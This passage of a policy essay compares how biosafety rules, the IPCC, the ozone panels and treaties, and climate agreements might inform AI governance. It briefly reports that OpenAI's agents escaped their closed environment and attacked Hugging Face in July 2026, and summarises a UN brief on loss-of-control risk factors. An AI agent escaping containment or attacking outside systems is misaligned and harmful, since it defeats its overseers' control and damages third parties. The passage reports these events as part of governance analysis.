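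Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance under one part of the policy and 180 under another. NIH is using the shorter period, which ends in mid-November, and is keeping the suspended projects on hold until its own requirements are ready (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

### Laboratories that the money does not reach

Nearly everyone who spliced DNA in 1975 depended on public grants. That is no longer true of biologists, and an institution that takes no federal money still has no duty to follow these rules. The 2026 policy "strongly" encourages it to follow them and warns that refusal may count against later applications. Institutions that do take federal money must report risky work they fund in other ways. This closes a gap that appeared in 2022, when Boston University argued that it had not needed to consult NIH about an experiment combining two coronavirus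 variants because it had paid for the work itself. Karmella Haynes, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, said that year that a broadly applicable policy would be ideal but that enforcing it was "beyond our charge", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. Britain adopted binding regulations much earlier, and from 1978 they required anyone planning genetic manipulation, including companies, to notify the authorities.

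American money gives Washington some say over foreign laboratories, but the new policy reduces it. Agencies may no longer fund life-science research in "countries of concern", including China, and must check that local oversight meets American standards before funding it elsewhere. American taxpayers no longer pay for risky work in countries of concern, but the government also loses the conditions attached to its grants, including the right to demand reports. A laboratory that finds another sponsor can continue the same experiments, and American officials will know less about them. This may matter little, since the long dispute over American-funded work in Wuhan suggests that officials did not use that right well when they had it.

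### Who judges the research

Most of the people who wrote the rules at Asilomar did work that the rules would restrict. They had an interest in resuming their experiments, but few others understood those experiments. NIH later had the same conflict of interest, because its job is to promote biomedical research and its staff decided which proposals deserved extra scrutiny.

The 2026 policy partly separates the two roles. The national body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must include specialists in security, ethics and law enforcement as well as microbiology. But the researcher still makes the first judgement, and a panel at the institution that will receive the grant makes the second. Even panel members with no stake in the experiment may prefer not to cost their employer several million dollars. The random audits are therefore probably the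 most useful part of the scheme, provided the auditors have enough time and staff.

### Too weak or too strict?

Critics of the research emphasize how many people a pandemic could kill. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible deaths to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is more than three million times smaller than even the lower of the critics' probabilities.

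No committee can sensibly pick a midpoint between estimates this far apart. The critics used the record of infections at high-containment laboratories in general, while Fouchier gave his own laboratory credit for extra safeguards such as vaccinated staff. His figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes, such as the accidents of 2014. But the critics' range is also uncertain, and it applies to only a small number of experiments, so it gives no reason to stop most work on pathogens.

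Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has opposed these experiments for years, welcomes the new policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He notes that most of the policy's seven categories appeared in a 2004 expert report, which governments neglected. He likes the broad wording because no list can cover everything biologists will try.

Microbiologists object to that breadth. The American Society for Microbiology warns that ending some of the research would weaken the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

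The suspensions of 2025 support this complaint. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, states that of 40 halted projects, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen, and more than a year later these projects were still on hold.

There is less evidence of lasting damage to research groups. Fouchier and Kawaoka both went back to bird flu after the pause of 2014 to 2017, so well-established teams with other projects and funding can survive an interruption of three years, though a young researcher on a two-year contract may not. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left the field or chose a safer subject.

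Lipsitch himself has doubts about the 2026 policy. He said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a passage reprinted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He had given the 2024 rules an A minus, complaining mainly that they did not keep the public informed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist who worries more about losing useful research, also praised the 2024 rules and thinks the new policy will "put a chill" on the study of infectious disease. Since people on opposite sides of the argument both preferred the earlier rules, vagueness is probably a bigger fault in the new policy than strictness or leniency.

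### Rules that AI companies write for themselves

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that descend from Asilomar's classes. More capable models would need stronger safeguards, and the company pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition has some logic, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it also makes a pause less likely as the race gets closer, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer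 adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to stop. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem by stopping together, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided independently when to pause some of their training in 2026.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at least a joint commitment. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law, whereas a university that ignores the NIH guidelines can lose its grants.

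Six companies should find it easier to agree than the 155 people at Asilomar did, but frontier AI developers have no common funder. They get their money from investors and customers, and the government's nearest equivalent to a grant condition is a clause in its own contracts, which a company with enough private business can afford to refuse.

Commercial pressure was also weaker in 1975. The following year, Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to sell the products of gene cloning. According to South Seattle Emerald, biologists probably could not repeat Asilomar even in their own field, because researchers with money at stake no longer discuss unfinished work openly. AI companies guard their methods at least as closely.

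The third difference is that containment is harder to test for AI. Biologists could release a weakened bacterium into soil or sewage samples, count the survivors and adjust the rules. AI developers test whether a model can escape its closed environment, but a model that fails today may succeed with better tools or instructions, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did escape. The companies also haven't agreed on a list of experiments that nobody should do yet, as in Asilomar's last row. The accord would be a natural place for such a list. But with no funder to enforce it, the list would need a statute, as the American government has already conceded for privately funded work on pathogens.

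## Expert panels that advise governments: climate, ozone and AI

A legislature writing such a statute would need technical advice. Standing panels of experts advise governments on climate change and the ozone layer, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created one for AI. People often call it an IPCC for AI. The ozone panels are less well known, but they answer some questions that the IPCC does not.

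### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. It assesses published research for 195 member governments. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. Their reports all go through the same steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
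3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. Experts and governments comment on a second draft. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment.
5. The authors write a final draft and a short summary for policymakers.
6. Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors in the room, until nobody objects to any sentence. They then accept the full report without editing it.

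In the last step, the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

The sixth assessment began in October 2015, when governments elected the bureau that led it, and ended with a synthesis report in March 2023.

| Working group | Authors | Review comments | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 234 | 78,007 | August 2021 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 270 | 62,418 | February 2022 |
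| Cutting emissions | 278 | 59,212 | April 2022 |

That makes 782 authors and almost 200,000 comments.

Line-by-line approval makes the text hard for governments to disown. In 2021 they all accepted that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". A delegate who disputes this in later negotiations contradicts their own government. A government can still leave the panel, as the United States said in January 2026 it would.

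One drawback of the IPCC's process is that it is slow. The physical science group stopped taking in new research at the end of January 2021, so the research it relied on was more than two years old when the synthesis report appeared. The 2022 session to approve the report on cutting emissions ran through an extra weekend. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the next reports should be ready.

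Approval also makes the wording more cautious. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that negotiators would use the groups against them. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, consider government approval a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding. The trade-off still looks good for a finding as broad as the cause of global warming, because a few years' delay does not make the finding wrong, but it would be a poor one for facts that change while the delegates argue.

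### Engineers on the ozone panel

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, have separate panels on the ozone layer and on the effects of ultraviolet light. Both work much like the IPCC's scientists. A third body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on what industry can use instead of the chemicals. Its committees include engineers from chemical manufacturers, refrigeration companies and other firms the treaty affects, as well as officials and academics.

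Halon 1301 shows how this works. It is a gas that puts out fires without soaking the equipment, and by the 1980s the owners of computer rooms, aircraft and oil platforms relied on it. Under the treaty's ratings it is ten times as damaging to ozone, weight for weight, as the commonest chlorofluorocarbons. In 1992 governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing it by the end of 1993. A government could ask for an exemption, but only for a use that passed four tests:

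1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society.
2. No acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible.
3. Users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce consumption and leaks.
4. Recycled or stockpiled supplies cannot meet the need.

The panel's halon committee, which included fire-protection engineers, applied these tests to the requests for 1994. Many computer rooms could manage with sprinklers, carbon dioxide or better smoke detection. Aircraft had no adequate substitute, so requests for them passed the second test, but they failed the fourth because a great deal of halon sat in cylinders in buildings that no longer needed it. Users could also save halon by no longer releasing it in equipment tests and training. The committee advised that recycled halon would cover the remaining needs, and in November 1993 governments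 accepted this and allowed no new production for 1994.

Airliners still carry recycled halon in their cargo holds, which supports the committee's view that halon was hard to replace in some uses but that this was no reason to make more. If governments had asked only whether a substitute existed, they would probably have allowed production to continue. The committee could tell that more production was unnecessary because its members knew how much halon their customers held and how they wasted it, information that people didn't usually publish in journals.

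The same members had money at stake. Companies that made halon benefited if there was no substitute, so they and the companies selling substitutes had reason to challenge each other's claims in committee. Large customers mostly wanted something that worked. Governments nominate the members, but members sit as individuals. They advise on what is feasible, and governments make the decisions. In 2012 governments adopted a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines for the whole panel. Members disclose their interests, and someone with a direct stake in a decision may have to stand aside.

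This did not always produce strict results. Industrialised countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, in 2005, except for critical uses. For that year governments let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount, largely for crops whose growers said they had no affordable alternative. By 2016 the American exemption was below 1% of the 1991 amount. A strawberry grower's claim about costs is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a sprinkler puts out a fire, and the applicants supplied much of the evidence.

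### Judging a harm and judging a remedy

How much harm a technology does and what its makers and users can do about it are different questions. An atmospheric chemist can work out how much ozone a tonne of halon destroys, and people will trust the answer more if no halon manufacturer pays her. An airline's engineers, unlike the chemist, can say whether the airline could do without halon, but they have an interest in the answer, so someone has to check what they say.

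The IPCC's third working group does assess remedies, but it works from published studies, and nobody asks it to decide whether a particular steelworks needs more time. The two AI panels resemble the IPCC in this respect.

| Body | Who writes | Main evidence | Role of governments | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of researchers | Published research | Approve the outline and summary | Every six to seven years |
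| Ozone technology panel | Engineers, officials and academics | Members' experience, and data from governments and firms | Decide on exemptions | Every year, with a full assessment every four |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | Published research | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Every year, with updates |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members | Existing research | Appoint the members | Every year, with briefs |

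The 30 countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, led the 96 experts who published the first edition in January 2025, and a shorter update followed that October. The second edition appeared in February 2026. At a session that month, Bengio said the main change since the first edition was that AI agents could now work for long periods, use login credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026).

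The UN panel has a broader remit, which includes jobs, human rights and culture but excludes military uses. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026 for three years. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the panel. The panel first met in early March and released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) about four months later. A fuller report is expected in 2027, according to the Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

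### Independence without approval

The governments that designed the UN panel disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give some guidance on administration and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution with no explanation of how the panel would set its own rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets such rules.

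Governments do not approve the UN panel's text. This saves months, but it also means that they have not accepted the findings and can ignore any they dislike. The text is still cautious. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Forty experts from many disciplines can weaken a sentence just as government delegates can. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, but its July report mostly smooths them over. They have a point, because the disagreements about AI are often what a government most needs to know about. For example, a minister deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe learns little from the findings on which all the experts agree.

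Independence from companies was less controversial among governments, but it is hard to achieve. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft (SITA, *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*). The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support, but Tucker and colleagues found no disclosure of amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts". Whether or not he is right,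 the panel could easily answer much of the criticism by publishing each member's declaration of interests.

Company employees would be more useful to the panel if they could share unpublished knowledge, as the halon engineers did. But the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it gives the panel no power to demand a developer's test results or logs. Members serve in a personal capacity, and employees have no right to disclose their employers' secrets. Having industry members therefore hurts the panel's reputation without bringing most of the benefit they could offer.

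It also depends on what developers choose to publish. The July report warns that the institutions for independent testing are still "embryonic", but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The *International AI Safety Report* has the same problem, since its authors can ask companies for comments but cannot compel them to share data.

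### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The panel calls its central problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The July report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If this continues, systems will handle tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long by the time the next yearly report appears. Over a seven-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would mean twelve doublings, making the tasks about four thousand times as long. The trend may well not last that long, but a panel working at the IPCC's pace could not find out in time that it had ended.

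A yearly report can still cover things that change slowly, such as which countries own the computing power or why tests of AI systems are unreliable. For faster developments, the UN Scientific Panel on AI may issue shorter briefs at any time. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions researchers had long warned about were present in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel's members conclude that stopping this incident does not assure that people can keep control of more capable agents. They do not predict a severe loss of control, but they refuse to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

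Ten weeks is fast for an international body, and the brief came out as world leaders were gathering for the General Assembly. But the members released it as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Even with its long review process, the IPCC published a claim in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which it had to withdraw in 2010. A panel that writes in weeks will make more such mistakes and should plan to correct them openly. However fast it works, the panel can't inspect OpenAI's systems for itself, so it can't settle a dispute about what happened inside the company.

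### A technology panel for AI

The September brief also reviews safety practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which is closer to the kind of question the ozone panel answers. But the UN panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and nobody refers individual cases to it. A body like the halon committee would review developers' claims one at a time. Suppose a company says it cannot measure a model's hacking ability without connecting the model to the real internet. Security engineers from a rival developer and a cloud provider could judge whether a simulated network would be good enough, what it would cost, and how soon the company could build one.

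Such a committee would be harder to balance than the one on halon. Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them gain if the committee finds a safeguard too expensive. Security firms and large customers could argue the other side, though they know less about how developers train their models. AI developers also face no deadline like the one governments had already set for the ozone engineers, under which a company that withheld a solution risked losing its market to one that offered it.

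The findings about AI would also go out of date sooner. A substitute that puts out engine fires will keep working because the fires stay the same. But Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, warns that established safety practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor. A committee that approved a simulated network for one generation of models would have to test it again for the next.

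## Obligations on an industry: the ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol set the deadline that the halon engineers worked to. Since governments adopted the treaty in September 1987, its members have cut their production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by nearly 99%. The climate treaties began with the UN Framework Convention in 1992, and greenhouse gas emissions are still at or near a record high. In both cases governments took on obligations that they then had to impose on industry, so comparing the two helps show when this approach works.

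### How the parts of the Montreal Protocol fitted together

The original treaty listed only eight chemicals: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons. Industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. The treaty defines consumption by a simple sum:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

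A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as having consumed 70. Officials weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone before adding up the amounts. The limit applied to the five CFCs together, so a country could first cut whichever was easiest to replace.

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere. The treaty's members tightened the schedule twice in five years.

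| Meeting | What industrialised countries had to do about the original CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve consumption from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996 |

They could move this fast because the treaty treats a tighter limit on a listed chemical as an "adjustment", which national parliaments do not have to ratify. Members must first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote binds everyone, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. They have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a country that held out could lose a vote. The London cuts, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding new chemicals to the list requires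 an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment agreed in London on the same day took effect in August 1992.

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and later rules banned exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. This kept manufacturers from moving to a country without limits, and it made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. A country that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was making the same cuts as members.

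Trade restrictions were a weaker threat to China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Neither signed in 1987. The treaty already gave developing countries ten more years to make each cut, but China and India also wanted help with the cost, since richer countries had caused nearly all the damage. In London the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. It began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The committee that runs the fund has equal numbers of seats for developing and industrialised countries, and it has since approved more than $4 billion.

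Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them.

### The producers and their substitutes

In the mid-1980s the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies made most of the rest. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely. In March 1988, six months after governments adopted the treaty, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

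In 1987 DuPont had no finished substitute for CFCs in most uses, although some people conclude that the treaty succeeded because the company already had one to sell. The timing of its research suggests that the prospect of regulation led to the substitutes more than the substitutes led to regulation. The replacements cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs stayed legal. Once a phase-out was certain, producers could expect to keep their customers and perhaps charge them more.

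Companies that used CFCs found many of the alternatives themselves. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and some discovered that they could use water instead or that a different way of soldering made cleaning unnecessary. Makers of spray cans switched to other propellants.

One family of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), does no significant harm to ozone but warms the climate. The HFC most common in car air conditioners traps well over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members amended the treaty to reduce HFCs too. They could correct the mistake using the treaty's existing procedure, fund and inspection of trade records.

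### CFC-11 and the evidence in the air

The treaty relies on governments to report their own production and trade. By 2010 all of them had promised to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and the reports showed almost none. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was still making the gas.

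Their evidence came from stations that sample the air far from industry. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have fallen faster as old foam and refrigerators released less of it, but the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. The gas had also become less evenly spread between the northern and southern hemispheres, and samples from Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

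*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the source with measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. CFC-11 concentrations there jumped when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best explained the jumps. Eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

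Air measurements could trace the emissions to provinces but not to individual factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies in 2018, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers, although it reported finding much less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

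The system passed this test, but about five years went by between the start of the increase and its publication, and some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam and will leak out for decades. It passed because the scientists needed nobody's permission to sample the air, and because the Chinese government was willing to act against its own companies. If the government had refused, the treaty's members would have responded as they usually do to a breach, with a plan for returning to compliance and often money to help. They took that approach with Russia, which kept making CFCs after its 1996 deadline until foreign donors helped pay to close its plants in 2000.

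### Binding targets and chosen pledges

The climate treaties contain two kinds of obligation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits for industrialised countries, intended to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member submits a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, but each government chooses what to promise.

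| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Governments negotiate it and write it into the treaty | Each government sets its own every five years |
| What a country reports | Its emissions each year, and any credits it has bought or sold | Its emissions and its progress, at least every two years |
| Who reviews the report | Expert teams, which can refer a problem to an enforcement body | Expert teams, and then other governments, which may ask questions |
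| What follows a missed target | The country must make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and may not sell credits | Nothing, though a committee may offer advice |

A Paris member must submit a pledge and take steps to meet it, but it breaks no rule by missing it.

Kyoto's penalties were stricter on paper than in practice. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada was emitting well above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of credits. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took part to the end met their obligations, nine of them with the help of credits. Global emissions still kept rising, and the compliance record looks better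 than it is because the countries most likely to fail had left or never joined. Several members also achieved large cuts without any climate policy, because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990.

The Paris Agreement dropped the penalties in exchange for the participation of nearly every country. By August 2026, 154 countries had submitted new pledges covering 71% of global emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). That is a far larger share than Kyoto's limits ever covered, but nothing in the agreement ensures that the pledges are enough to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to no more than 1.5°C.

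### Emissions and the Antalya conference

Current pledges do not add up to that goal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the two every year. The summary of its October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small to show that emissions have peaked. Growth has slowed from about 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since. Even on the most favourable path UNEP still considers possible, warming would reach 1.7–1.8°C before falling. That path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

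The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, the pledges to 2.6°C, and the pledges plus all net-zero targets to about 2.1°C. The article also notes that the gap between pledges and policies seems to have narrowed. This is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. The departure of a failing member improved the figures under Kyoto too.

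The COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without adopting its main political text, the proposed Antalya Pact. The draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them, and it kept references to carbon capture, which opponents feared would excuse further fossil fuel production. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

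Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure to reach a decision at COP31. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the European Union for threatening to walk out, and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Both accounts can be true, because under a consensus rule either side can stop a decision.

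The conference did settle 36 other items, including new arrangements for a fund that helps poor countries adapt to warming, and about 80 countries signed a voluntary target for electricity use. But members failed to agree on what information a national pledge should contain or on changing how they make decisions. The climate convention has never adopted its draft rules on voting, so it has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote.

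The United States took no part in the negotiations, although 19 Democratic members of Congress planned to attend, according to the Hindustan Times' *US delegations of Congress-elects to participate in UN climate summit* (2026). The country had left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered it out of 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and the IPCC. Its exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). After that, it will have no treaty duty to report its emissions. The IPCC is not a treaty, so leaving it means ending official participation and funding. American scientists can still publish the research that the panel assesses. Trump's list did not include the Montreal Protocol.

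### Paris or cheaper technology

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming for this century was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's 2025 report credits the agreement with a key role in lowering that projection, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. On this view, regular pledges and reviews pushed governments to pass laws and persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last.

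The rival explanation is that clean energy became cheap enough for governments to choose it without a treaty. German subsidies and Chinese mass production had already cut the price of solar panels by more than half in the seven or eight years before Paris. Solar and wind then grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

The projection based on current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes some of that drop to changes in method. The projection based on pledges later rose from between 2.3 and 2.5°C to 2.6°C. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) attributes the rise partly to the American withdrawal and partly to UNEP's revised estimates of past emissions. The projection based on current policies did not change. This rough test suggests that membership affects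 what governments promise more directly than what they do, although a broken promise may take years to show up in emissions.

Cheaper technology probably explains more of the fall than the treaty's obligations do. But policy partly helped make the technology cheaper, since German electricity customers paid for solar power long before it could compete. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have cut emissions in many places. The Paris Agreement may have encouraged some of those policies, but nobody can say how many governments would have adopted them without it.

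### Where AI resembles each case

AI resembles the ozone case in having few suppliers. A handful of companies train frontier models, and even fewer design and make the chips. As with CFCs, governments could cover most of the activity by regulating a few firms, which could pass the rules on to their customers. A developer with better safety methods might support strict rules, as chemical companies with substitutes came to do, because the rules would hurt its competitors more.

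The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would transfer particularly well to AI. If national parliaments had to approve each new limit on training compute, a treaty would always be out of date. Members could instead agree in advance that a qualified majority may lower the limit. States would accept this only if the treaty narrowly defined what the majority could change, as the Montreal Protocol does.

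Demand for AI looks more like demand for fossil fuel than demand for refrigerant gases. Hospitals, banks, armies and schoolchildren use AI for different things, and many want more of it each year. Refrigerator owners did not care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of frontier models are often paying for the same capability that makes the models dangerous. For example, a model that can find software flaws for its owner can also find them for an attacker.

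Harmless substitutes for frontier models do exist for some work. A company could sort invoices with an older model or one built only for that task, and developers could still earn money from such products under a limit on stronger models. But a limit would hurt frontier developers far more than the Montreal Protocol hurt DuPont, for which CFCs were a sideline. An AI company valued for its next model may see a phase-out of frontier training as the end of its business.

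A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than a violation of either the ozone or climate treaties. Illegal CFC-11 emissions showed up in the air over a Japanese island, but a training run releases nothing comparable, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and informants. Russia's delay in closing its CFC plants did limited extra damage, whereas a forbidden model could cause harm before a compliance committee had met.

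### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, designed an AI agreement around the same combination of exclusion and benefits. O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would begin the scheme, and members would make three commitments:

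1. They regulate the development and use of frontier AI at home to protect public safety and global security.
2. They share the benefits of safe frontier systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise get little.
3. They act together to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, for example by restricting exports of AI chips and access to cloud computing.

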